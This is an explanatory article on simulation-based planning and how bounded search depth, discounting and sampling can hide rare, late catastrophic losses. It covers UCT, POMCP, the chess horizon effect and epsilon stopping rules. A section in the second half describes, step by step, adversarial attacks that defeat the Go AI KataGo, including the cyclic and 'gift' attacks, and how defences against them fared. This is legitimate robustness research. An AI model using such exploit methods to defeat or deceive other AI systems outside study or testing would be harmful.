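# Rare catastrophic outcomes beyond the horizon of bounded simulation planning

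## Planning by simulation

Planning by simulation is a way for a computer program to choose actions in an uncertain world. The program runs a model of the world forward many times, adds up the rewards and penalties in each run, and takes the action with the best average total. Researchers apply the method to robot navigation, board games and aircraft collision avoidance. Each run covers a limited number of steps, and the computer has time for a limited number of runs. The planner can therefore choose an action that carries a small chance of disaster, because a disaster that comes after the last simulated step, or that doesn't occur in any of the runs, is missing from the average.

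### States, rewards and returns

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The reward function gives the expected immediate payoff for taking an action in a state, and a cost is a negative reward. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

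A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each situation. The agent's goal, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts it, is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. If the process has no last step, that sum can grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward's weight for every step of delay. The return of one run is then

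r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward that arrives at once and r₃ the one that arrives three steps later. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 counts for 0.60 at ten steps' distance and for 0.077 at fifty. Kaelbling and colleagues point out another reading of the same sum: it equals the expected undiscounted total if the run has a probability of 1 − γ, here 5%, of ending at each step. (Some authors number the first reward 1 instead of 0, which shifts the labels by one and leaves the weights alone.)

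The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The value of an action, usually written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Choosing well means comparing these action values. An expectation weights every outcome by its probability, so an exact calculation would account for even the rarest disaster, but an approximate one can miss it.

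Often the agent cannot see the state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves through an office building with wheels that slip and sensors that sometimes register a corridor as a corner. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds observations to the MDP. After each action, the agent receives a signal whose probability depends on the action and the resulting state. The agent has to rely on its history of actions and observations, which it can condense into a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state.

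Their smallest example has four squares in a row, with the goal in the third. The other three look alike, and a move goes the wrong way one time in ten. An agent that starts out equally unsure among those three, moves east and does not see the goal should then give the first square a probability of 0.10, and the second and fourth 0.45 each. These probabilities come from Bayes' rule, which is easy to apply with four states but often infeasible with millions, so large problems call for sampling.

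Sampling needs a black-box simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward, plus an observation in the partially observable case. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, call it a generative model and place the information it provides midway between a full table of probabilities and a single stream of real experience. The planner gets only samples, not the probabilities themselves, but it can return to any state and try again.

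A simulator can model the world incorrectly. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, note that tree search often assumes that simulated and real dynamics are identical, which fits chess and Go better than most real settings. The numerical example below makes the same assumption, so its simulator includes the disaster with the correct probability, but the planner still misses it.

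### From simulated runs to one action

The simplest planner runs the simulator many times for each currently available action, without building a search tree. Each run starts with that action and then follows a crude fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. This continuation is called a rollout. The planner averages the returns from each action's runs and takes the action with the highest average.

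This method estimates each action's value as if the agent behaved carelessly afterwards. To get a better estimate, which allows for sensible later choices, the planner arranges the simulated futures in a tree, with the present situation at the root and branches for actions and their outcomes. It then calculates values from the far end of the tree towards the root, which is called backing up. An action's estimate is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the states that followed it in the samples. For example, if γ is 0.95 and an action gives a reward of 2 and leads, in three samples, to states worth 10, 10 and 4, its estimate is 2 + 0.95 × 8 = 9.6. The planner sets the value of the state above to that of its best action, then repeats the calculation one level up.

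Once it has estimates at the root, the agent takes the best action in the real environment, observes what happens, discards most or all of the tree, and plans again from the new situation. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning because the end of the lookahead moves forward with the agent. *Online Planning*, a chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022) by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, treats this approach as common to all the methods it covers, which differ in how they explore courses of action.

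A task can last far more steps than any single search covers. In *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), the planner builds a tree of depth H at every step, executes one action and then builds another tree. The episode runs until the agent reaches the goal or falls into a hole. In one set of tests, on a 16-by-16 grid, H was 2, 5 or 11.

### Sparse sampling

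Kearns and colleagues gave a simple algorithm for building the tree, with a fixed depth H and width C. At the root, the algorithm calls the simulator C times for each of the k actions, which gives kC child states. It repeats this at every new state until the tree reaches depth H. It then assigns zero to the states at the bottom and backs values up to the root by averaging over the C samples of each action and taking the maximum over actions.

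The algorithm was notable because the tree width C and depth H it requires do not depend on the number of states. Even if the world has infinitely many states and the sampled tree covers a vanishing fraction of the possible paths, the chosen action is close to optimal, provided H and C are large enough for the desired accuracy. However, the running time grows as (kC)^H, where k is the number of actions. With two actions and three samples of each, a tree of depth 10 has about 60 million leaves, and a tree of depth 90 has about 10^70.

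Kearns and colleagues proved that some exponential growth in computation is unavoidable for any planner that has only a simulator and guarantees near-optimal behaviour in every MDP. Their proof uses a binary tree of depth H in which one randomly chosen leaf has a reward and all other states have none. Simulator calls provide no information about where the reward is until one reaches it, so finding it takes on the order of 2^H calls.

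Among other ways to reduce computation, they suggested multiplying the number of samples by γ² at each successive level, because discounting gives distant estimates little influence at the root. This reduces the running time to roughly the square root of the original and adds little error to the values, but it also leaves fewer samples at the deeper levels, where a delayed loss would occur.

### Monte Carlo tree search and UCT

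Sparse sampling spends as much effort on hopeless actions as on good ones. Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree one simulation at a time and lets earlier results steer later ones. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced the version that became standard, UCT, short for "UCB applied to trees". UCB1, the rule inside it, comes from the study of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a gambler must divide plays between the machine that looks best and machines that have had too few plays to judge. UCT treats every node of the tree as such a problem. At state s it picks the action with the largest value of

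Q(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the average return from simulations that took action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search tried a in s, and c sets the strength of exploration. The square-root term gives a bonus to actions the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the action and grows slowly while the search tries others.

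*Online Planning* works through an example from the number-sliding game 2048 with c = 100. The first simulation opens the root, and the next four try each move once, returning 72 for left, 44 for down, 36 for right and 88 for up. All four bonuses are now equal, so the next simulation chooses up again because it has the highest return. This time it returns 44, which lowers the average for up to 66. If the example continues one step further, the next simulation goes left, because left scores 72 plus a bonus of 127, while up, with two visits, scores 66 plus 90.

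Each simulation follows the upper-confidence rule until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree. It then adds a node for that state and estimates the rest of the return, commonly with a rollout. The search uses the result to update every average along the path. UCT backs up plain averages of returns, whereas sparse sampling takes a maximum, but the averages approach the maximum as the search sends a growing share of its simulations down the best branch.

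Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that for a problem with a finite horizon D, the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. On artificial game trees with B moves at each turn, they found that the number of simulations needed grew roughly as B^(D/2), about the square root of the size of the full tree. For discounted problems with no last step, they cut off the search at a finite horizon chosen for a desired accuracy. The guarantee then applies to the cut-off problem, and to the original only to the extent that the two agree.

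### POMCP

In *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, Silver and Veness (2010) extended UCT to problems with hidden states. In their algorithm, POMCP, each tree node represents a history of actions and observations, because the agent cannot observe the state directly. Each node stores a visit count, an average return and a set of particles. Each particle is one possible hidden state, and the particles at a node together approximate the agent's belief there.

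Each simulation draws one particle from the root and treats it as the true state. The planner chooses an action by the upper-confidence rule and passes the state and action to the simulator, which returns a next state, an observation and a reward. The action and observation determine the next node. The simulation adds its current state as a particle to each tree node it visits, and switches to a rollout when it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes the same sequence and the update that follows, in which the real observation determines which descendant of the root becomes the root of the next search. The new root's particles serve as the new belief, and the planner deletes the branches that the real observation has ruled out.

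Planning by simulation is attractive because it requires neither explicit probabilities nor exact Bayesian updates. Silver and Veness ran hundreds of thousands of simulations a second. On a Mars-rover problem with 247,808 states, POMCP matched the leading offline solver, using 4 seconds of computation per decision where the solver used 1,000 seconds in advance. They also built a partially observable Pac-Man with about 10^56 states, a penalty of 100 for dying and γ = 0.95. In this game, POMCP without domain knowledge scored 260 on average (before discounting), compared with 130 for rollouts without a tree.

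Most state-of-the-art POMDP planners are still online methods that work by sampling, according to *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025). *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) describes POMCP and its relatives as replanning from the current belief at every step. Current planners differ mainly in how they estimate the value of a leaf. According to *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026), POMCP and its continuous-space successor POMCPOW use rollouts, DESPOT and AdaOPS use upper and lower bounds on the value, and BetaZero uses a trained neural network. The leaf estimate has to stand in for everything the tree does not reach, which is usually a lot. *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing online planners tend to perform poorly when a problem requires more than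 about 15 steps of lookahead.

### A fast action and a slow one

A small invented problem shows how such a planner goes wrong. The agent chooses once, at the start, between two actions. "Fast" gives an immediate reward of 5 and cannot be undone. With probability 1 in 1,000, it also starts a hidden fault that gives a reward of −1,000,000 at step 100. "Slow" gives a reward of 0 and never starts the fault. All other rewards are 0.

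With γ = 0.95, the weight at step 100 is 0.95^100, or 0.00592, so the fault, if it exists, reduces the return by about 5,920. Its probability is 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected loss 5.92. Fast is therefore worth 5 − 5.92 = −0.92 and slow is worth 0, so the agent should choose slow, though the margin is narrow. The value of fast is an average over two very different kinds of run. In 999 of 1,000 simulations fast returns 5, and in the remaining one it returns about −5,916.

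If every simulation stops after 90 steps and counts whatever follows as zero, each run of fast returns exactly 5. Some runs still contain the fault, because the simulator draws it correctly at the moment of the action, but none lasts long enough to include the resulting loss. Fast therefore scores 5 and slow scores 0, and running more simulations would not change this. The 90-step limit is realistic, since Silver and Veness ended their simulations when the discount weight fell below 0.01, which takes about 90 steps at this γ.

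Here the planner misses the loss because it falls after the last simulated step. Discounting could also make the loss too small to change the planner's choice. At γ = 0.94, the same fault, if simulated at step 100, would count for only about 2, against the 5 gained from fast. The fault's rarity could also hide it, because a planner that looks the full 100 steps ahead but runs only 300 simulations of fast will probably never sample the fault.

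## What a fixed search depth leaves out

A planner that stops every simulation after D steps works with only part of the return. The full return is

(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(D−1) r_(D−1)) + γ^D (r_D + γr_(D+1) + γ²r_(D+2) + …)

The planner simulates rewards up to its search depth, and these make up the visible return. The rewards beyond that depth are the tail, which a planner treats as zero if it doesn't include an estimate of them.

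### How large the tail can be

Suppose that no single reward or loss is larger than some number Rmax. The right-hand bracket then adds up to at most Rmax × (1 + γ + γ² + …). That series equals 1/(1 − γ), so the size of the tail, positive or negative, is at most

γ^D · Rmax/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95 and a search depth of D = 90 steps, γ^D is 0.0099 and 1/(1 − γ) is 20. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discounted rewards beyond that depth total at most 0.2 in magnitude, which few designers would worry about. In the problem with the fast and slow actions, a single loss can reach 1,000,000, and the same formula gives a bound of about 198,000.

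That figure would be the tail if the agent lost a million at every step from step 90 onwards. For fast, the actual tail is −5,920 in a run with the fault and −5.92 on average. The bound is so much larger because it depends only on the size of the worst loss, not on how often it occurs or how probable it is.

Each extra step of depth shrinks the bound by 5%. The planner would have to simulate 310 steps to bring it below 2.5, so that no pair of tails could overturn a visible lead of 5. Each tenfold increase in the largest possible loss adds about 45 steps. In practice, the depth D is often set using a small number called epsilon, which need not depend on Rmax.

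### When the cutoff changes the choice

A large tail does no harm if every action has the same one. Write V(a) for the expected visible return of action a and T(a) for its expected tail, discounting included. The planner chooses fast if V(fast) is larger than V(slow). That choice is wrong if

T(slow) − T(fast) > V(fast) − V(slow)

In the example, the left side is 5.92 and the right side is 5, so the cutoff reverses the decision. If the fault could also start by itself after slow, with the same probability of 1 in 1,000, both tails would be −5.92 and the left side would be zero. Fast would then be the correct choice, even though the search left out a loss of a million.

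Stopping after D steps changes the value of any policy by at most the tail bound, so the value of the best policy that starts with a given action changes by no more than that. If one action leads by more than twice the bound over the first D steps, it remains better when later steps are counted. Otherwise, the chosen action can fall short of the best one by at most twice the bound. For fast and slow, twice the bound is about 396,000, which is correct but far too large to be useful, since the real shortfall is 0.92.

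### Two simulators that agree for 90 steps

More samples would not correct the error. Suppose simulator A is the one in the example, where the fault reduces the reward by 1,000,000 at step 100, and simulator B is the same program except that the fault doesn't affect the reward. For the first 90 steps, A and B return the same states and rewards with the same probabilities, whatever the planner does. If they also use the same random numbers, their outputs during those steps are identical.

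A planner that never goes past step 90 must therefore choose fast equally often in A and in B. But fast is wrong in A, where it is worth −0.92, and right in B, where it is worth 5. If the planner chooses fast with probability p, it errs with probability p in A and 1 − p in B, so in at least one of them it errs half the time or more. No number of runs of this length would let the planner tell A from B.

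Always choosing slow gives up no more than 5 in either case, but it would fail on a simulator C that produced the same output for 90 steps and then assigned the loss to slow.

The argument assumes that the planner stops at step 90, but a black-box simulator doesn't require this. The planner could pass the last state back to the simulator and continue. Eleven more calls per run, about 12% more computation, would take it past the reward at step 100, and with enough runs it would then find the difference between A and B. The planner misses this difference because it stops at step 90, and a planner with a complete table of probabilities would make the same mistake if it stopped there.

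A black-box simulator removes one way to check for large losses beyond the search depth. Given an explicit model, a program can list the states that carry a large loss and work backwards to the actions that lead there. But whatever depth a planner picks with a black box, two simulators can agree up to that depth and differ after it. A guarantee therefore needs outside information, such as a known Rmax together with a discount factor below 1, which limits how much the values under the two simulators can differ.

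### Greedy and patient

In the example above, the loss is rare and heavily discounted as well as late. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) give a case where lateness alone causes the problem. They study learning from logged data, where a program must work out a good policy from a fixed record of past experience and cannot try anything new. Many such programs train on short segments of the record instead of whole episodes, and the paper is about what they lose by doing so.

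In their problem, the agent moves one step at a time along a chain of states, whatever it chooses. At each of H + 1 states, where H is the segment length, it picks "greedy" for a reward of 1 or "patient" for 0. A single greedy choice sets a flag. At the end of the chain, an agent with the flag set falls into a trap and loses M, which is larger than H + 1, while any other agent finishes safely with a reward of 0. The problem has no discounting or randomness.

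With H = 9 and M = 1,000, an agent that is always greedy collects 10, then loses 1,000 and ends with −990. A patient agent ends with 0. An objective that stops before the final step scores the greedy agent 10 and the patient agent 0, so an agent that maximizes it will be greedy. The resulting loss grows with M, which has no upper limit.

This example also applies to planning with a simulator, because it depends only on which rewards are included in the sum. One greedy step makes the penalty unavoidable. The greedy action is then the better choice at every remaining state, so a deeper search later in the chain would not help.

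Nidadala and Guthi's two other counterexamples apply more directly to logged data. In one, the agent chooses left or right at the start and then follows the same chain either way, with a reward of 1 at the end for left and 0 for right. The learner trains only on segments that begin after the choice and stop before the reward, so the segments are the same whichever way the agent went. In the other, left and right lead to separate chains, but the program's internal representation gives matching states on the two chains the same description. The segments again omit the final states, so even unlimited data would not show which choice was better. A planner with a simulator at least has a record of which action started each run. The proof is otherwise similar to the argument about simulators A and B, because identical data cannot support different conclusions.

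The paper argues that shortening the horizon can be safe only if at least one of three conditions holds: policies with different full returns produce different short segments, short returns rank policies in the same order as full returns, or the data and the representation preserve every distinction that matters to the decision. Meeting one condition is not always enough. In the greedy chain, the two policies produce different segments, but the short objective still picks the wrong policy. For a planner that adds up simulated rewards, the ranking condition is the one to check.

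These results are all theoretical, and they come from problems designed to make short horizons fail. Nidadala and Guthi accept that shorter horizons have helped offline learning on hard benchmarks, but they take this as a sign that the benchmark tasks happened to suit the method.

### The horizon effect in chess

Chess programmers ran into the same problem decades earlier. A classical chess program looks a fixed number of plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and then scores the position, for example by counting the pieces. In 1973, the chess programmer Hans Berliner coined the term "horizon effect" for the errors a program makes when something important happens just after the last ply it searches.

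The program may also sacrifice material to push a loss beyond its search depth. Suppose it searches six plies and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. If it sacrifices a rook, the opponent has to respond, which delays the loss of the queen until the eighth ply. The six-ply search then shows only the loss of the rook, so the program chooses the sacrifice. It loses the rook and then the queen as well.

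Discounted planning can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a fault already under way will cause a loss of 1,000 at step 85, and an action with an immediate loss of 10 would delay the larger loss to step 95. With γ = 0.95, the discounted value of the larger loss is 12.8 at step 85 and 7.7 at step 95. Delaying it therefore gives a total of −17.7, against −12.8 for doing nothing. A planner that stops after 90 steps leaves out the loss at step 95, so it scores the delay at −10 and chooses it.

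The ladder in Go shows what a fixed search depth can miss. A player whose stones are about to be captured can delay the capture by adding one stone at a time. If the chase reaches the edge of the board with no friendly stone there to help, the player loses the original stones and all the added ones. A search that stops halfway through the chase scores the stones as saved.

Berliner also described the reverse error, which had received less attention. A program may take an advantage immediately because it lies within the search depth, even though the program could have gained the same advantage later, often in a better form.

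Chess programs usually address this with quiescence search. When a program reaches its normal depth, it checks whether the position is quiet. If pieces are open to capture or a king is in check, it searches further, usually considering only captures and similar forcing moves, and counts the pieces once the position is quiet. Restricting the moves keeps the extra search from growing without end, though it can still take up a large share of the computing time in unstable games such as Go and reversi.

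This works in chess because danger is often visible on the board, as when a queen stands on an attacked square. In the fast and slow problem, the run at step 90 has produced no reward or loss since the first step, so a test for instability based on recent rewards would detect nothing and the search would stop. The designer would need a test that detects the fault itself, which requires already knowing what to look for.

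### When deeper search makes choices worse

Searching deeper usually improves a decision, but it can make one worse simply because of where the search stops. Suppose an action brings an immediate reward of 1, a loss of 1,000 at step 95 and a reward of 3,000 at step 105, while doing nothing brings 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the action is worth 7.1, so the agent should take it. A planner that stops after 90 steps values the action at 1 and takes it. A planner that stops after 100 steps includes the loss but not the larger gain that follows, so it values the action at −6.7 and rejects it.

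In the 1980s, researchers found a less obvious form of this problem, which they called lookahead pathology. In some artificial two-player games, searching deeper systematically led to worse moves. The early results were for minimax, which assumes each player picks the move best for itself. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) asked whether UCT, a form of Monte-Carlo tree search, behaves the same way.

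One study tested UCT on artificial games in which every position is a win for one player or the other. If the player to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 1, all moves but one lose the win. The study generated 500 games for each setting, ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations, and counted how often UCT chose the right first move.

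At a critical rate of 1, UCT became less accurate as its search budget grew, regardless of the exploration constant, the number of moves per position or the method of scoring leaves. At a rate of 0.9, the effect appeared mainly in games with many moves per position and with settings that made UCT explore more evenly. At 0.5, the effect had almost disappeared.

UCT's averages explain much of this. For a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, one can calculate from Nguyen and Ramanujan's formulas what share of positions are wins for the first player after a good first move and after a bad one. The shares are 100% and 50% at two plies, 75% and 62.5% at four, and 69% and 66% at six. A search that spreads its effort evenly fills its averages with deep positions, where good and bad moves look nearly the same even if the value of every position is correct.

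Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that result for perfect position values, but only with an enormous exploration constant, about 233,000 for a search of 10,000 nodes in games whose outcomes are worth 1 or −1. Their experiments found the effect at much lower constants. It is less clear whether the effect matters in real games. In their samples of chess positions, 40–50% had an estimated critical rate above 0.9, but earlier work had found pathology only in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise users to plot decision quality against search budget for their own problem before relying on a bigger search.

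Here the extra search adds correct information, but averaging dilutes it, so the cause is different from a missed tail. Even so, someone worried about distant losses can't safely rely on searching deeper.

### What planners put at the cutoff

Instead of searching deeper, a planner can use a better estimate of the value beyond the cutoff. An error of e in that estimate at depth D changes the value at the root by at most γ^D · e. The tail bound is the special case where the estimate is zero and the error is at its maximum, Rmax/(1 − γ).

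The simplest estimate of the rewards beyond the search depth is zero, which sparse sampling uses. This does no harm when those rewards are small or about the same for every action, but it gives the wrong answer in the fast and slow problem, for the reasons above.

A rollout can pick up a loss beyond the tree if it runs long enough. POMCP's limit also applied to its rollouts, so at γ = 0.95 they would have ended before step 100. A rollout's result also depends on its own crude policy. An agent moving at random beside a cliff will often fall where a sensible agent would not. It may also never reach a hazard on the far side of the map that an agent heading for its goal would meet.

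Some planners, such as DESPOT, keep an upper and a lower bound on the value of each leaf. Suppose we know only that, in the fast and slow problem, no gain follows the first step and no single loss exceeds 1,000,000. Then the value of fast lies between about −198,000 and 5, and the value of slow between about −198,000 and 0. These intervals overlap almost completely, so they don't identify the better action, but they do show that a 90-step search hasn't determined which is better. Estimating the leaf value as zero hides this. Bounds from sampled simulations are less trustworthy because they omit any loss that the samples omit.

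Learned values are the most ambitious option. A program trains a neural network on the outcomes of many runs to estimate the whole future from a single state, so the estimate can reflect events far beyond the search depth. After fast, the average value at step 90 is about −599, which allows for both the 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault and the remaining ten steps of discounting. If the network had learned that number, the planner would score fast at 5 − 0.0099 × 599, or −0.92, and choose correctly without any extra depth. An error of up to 93 in the network's estimate would not change the choice. But if the training runs contained no fault, or ended before step 100, the network would learn a value near zero and the planner would still choose wrongly.

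### Learned values in Go

Go is a hard test for learned values because the only reward is the win or loss at the end of the game, with no discounting. Until the search reaches the end, the visible return is zero for every move, so the choice depends entirely on the estimates at the leaves. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, gets these estimates from a network trained on self-play games and combines them with Monte Carlo tree search. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches.

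In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat the Go AI KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, could query the copy's network, and learned only from its own moves. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained again, the program found what is now called the cyclic attack.

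The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Against KataGo without search, the attacker won all 1,000 games. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already far stronger than the best human players. It still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, though a ten-million-visit search takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Increasing the search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits to ten million, therefore lowered the attacker's win rate by only about 25 percentage points.

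The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. But an expert player on Wang and colleagues' team learned the attack from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. During the attack, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture.

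KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions taken from the attack. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 at only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence further, along with two of their own. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other in turn. They also trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional networks that KataGo then used, in case those networks caused the weakness. New attackers beat all three defences, mostly with variants of the ring.

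They also found a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on the research institute FAR.AI's website, gives further results for the December 2023 network. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's own site, covers the nine-round experiment.

| Network under attack | Attack | Attacker's win rate, by visits per move | Source |
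|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 100% without search; 97.3% at 4,096; 82% at 1 million; 72% at 10 million | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | Retrained cyclic | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, same defence | New cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | *Beyond the Board* |
| December 2023, same defence | Gift | 91% at 512 | Tseng and colleagues |
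| May 2024, same defence | Cyclic with a larger ring | 56% at 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, by the attacker trained in the ninth round | 42% at 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari", a new cyclic variant | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | *Iterated adversarial training* |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | "Stalling", a new cyclic variant | 91.5% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | *Iterated adversarial training* |
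| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |

More search helps in every row that allows a comparison, and it helps a great deal against the atari and stalling attacks. The defences also made attacks harder to find. Tseng and colleagues report that protecting KataGo against any one fixed attack is easy, but protecting it against the next variant is hard. Human players find the variants similar and about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo's training on one carried over poorly to another.

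KataGo's developers released the first official version to support transformer networks in July 2026 and began moving the main training run to them in late August, according to the project's training site. All the win rates in the table are for earlier networks or the experimental vision transformer. The vision transformer's defeat suggests that changing the architecture alone may not be enough to prevent such defeats.

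In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said during a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by playing deliberately chaotic moves, even when they give the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the remarks but doesn't identify the method as the cyclic attack or say which version of a program it works on. Programs are still stronger in ordinary play. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone handicap in his favour when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July, as 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports.

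### Whether the Go losses are a horizon failure

These defeats may be a horizon effect, since the ring is often lost long before the attacker captures it. *Iterated adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo could still have saved its group at move 232, lost the chance soon afterwards, and had the stones captured only at move 341. A search that stops after the group is lost but before it is captured depends on the network to detect the loss. A commenter on the *Beyond the Board* post suggested that the gift and atari attacks look like a "horizon blindspot problem", in which the collapse is too many steps ahead for the network to detect. The fall in win rates with more search fits this reading.

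Other evidence points to the network misjudging closed rings of stones. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by one stone, one with a closed ring and one without. KataGo's network processed the two positions differently in a few specific places, and training against the attack changed those same places. KataGo's developer has proposed that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. A network with that flaw would misjudge a ring whether the capture was five moves away or fifty. The two explanations are compatible, because a search needs to reach the capture only when the network's estimate at the leaf is wrong.

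The attacker also used a large amount of computing power, about 14% of what KataGo's training had used, to find positions that KataGo misjudges, and then steered every game towards them. Hazards such as a slippery corridor or a failing part do not seek out a planner's errors. The win rates therefore show how badly a learned value can fail when an opponent searches for its weak points, but they are little evidence of how often it would fail by accident. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before they did.

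## Stopping rules that use epsilon

Designers of planners often set the search depth indirectly, by choosing a small number, epsilon (ε), for a formula or test that determines when the search stops. The meaning of ε depends on the planner. In POMCP, it is the discount weight below which the planner stops simulating. In sparse sampling, it is the largest acceptable error in value, in the same units as the rewards. In DESPOT, it is a gap between an upper and a lower bound at the root of the tree. These differences matter most when one possible loss is far larger than any other reward, because POMCP's test doesn't depend on how large a loss can be.

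### POMCP's test on the discount weight

In Silver and Veness's pseudocode for POMCP, a procedure called Simulate keeps a depth counter that starts at 0. Its first line returns 0 if γ^depth is below ε. Otherwise, if the history is already in the tree, it simulates one step, which gives a reward r, and calls itself on the next state with the counter raised by 1. It multiplies the result by γ, adds r and returns the sum. If the history is not yet in the tree, Simulate calls Rollout, which begins with the same test and adds up rewards in the same way. Rollout continues from the current depth, so if the test stops simulations at depth 90, a simulation that leaves the tree at depth 12 has 78 steps of rollout left.

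The figure of 90 comes from ε = 0.01. With γ = 0.95, the weight is 0.0104 at depth 89 and 0.0099 at depth 90, so the call at depth 90 returns 0 and the simulation counts the rewards from steps 0 to 89. Lowering ε to 0.005 would extend the search to 104 steps and include the loss in the fast and slow problem, but a designer who didn't already know about the fault would have no reason to prefer 0.005 to 0.01.

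The test uses only the discount factor and the step number. If every loss in the simulator became 1,000 times larger, the search would still stop after 90 steps, although the missing part of the return could now be 1,000 times larger too. By the tail bound in the previous section, the test lets that missing part reach

ε · Rmax/(1 − γ)

which is 0.2 Rmax at these settings, or about 200,000 in the fast and slow problem.

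Leaving out reward size is sometimes right. Converting all rewards from dollars to cents doesn't change the best action, so it shouldn't change the search depth. The test goes wrong when losses grow relative to gains, because the best action may then change while the depth does not.

Silver and Veness did adjust another setting, the exploration constant c, to the size of the rewards. They set it to the highest return in trial runs of POMCP with c = 0, minus the lowest return in trial rollouts. Reward size therefore affects how widely POMCP explores but not how far ahead it looks. In the fast and slow problem, trial runs that stopped after 90 steps would return 5 or 0, so c would be 5. The possible loss of a million would affect neither c nor how far ahead POMCP looks.

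### PocMan and Battleship

In PocMan, Silver and Veness's version of Pac-Man, the rewards are −1 for each step, +10 for a food pellet, +25 for eating a ghost and −100 for dying. Death ends the game, so the −100 can occur only once. A death at step 90, just past the cutoff, would reduce the discounted return by 0.99, slightly less than the penalty for one move now, so ignoring it will seldom change the choice of move.

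If the penalty for dying were 100,000 instead, POMCP would still stop after 90 steps, even though the same death would reduce the return by 989, about the value of 99 food pellets eaten immediately.

Silver and Veness also tested POMCP on the game Battleship without discounting (γ = 1). The discount weight is then 1 at every depth, so it never falls below ε and the ε test never stops a simulation. Battleship simulations still end, because the board has 100 cells and the rules forbid firing at the same cell twice. In an undiscounted task without a natural end, the published procedures would run forever unless a programmer added a separate limit.

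### How the cutoff depends on the discount factor

The next table gives the depth at which POMCP's test stops a simulation when ε = 0.01. The last column gives the depth needed to keep the tail at or below 1 if a single loss could reach 1,000,000.

| Discount factor γ | Steps before the weight falls below 0.01 | Largest tail this permits | Steps needed for a tail of at most 1, if Rmax = 1,000,000 |
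|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90 | 0.2 Rmax | 328 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 1 Rmax | 1,833 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 10 Rmax | 20,713 |

A discount factor closer to 1 makes the search longer but also raises the limit on how much it can leave out. The weight at the cutoff is about 0.01 in every row, but at γ = 0.999 the weights after the cutoff shrink so slowly that they add up to 10.

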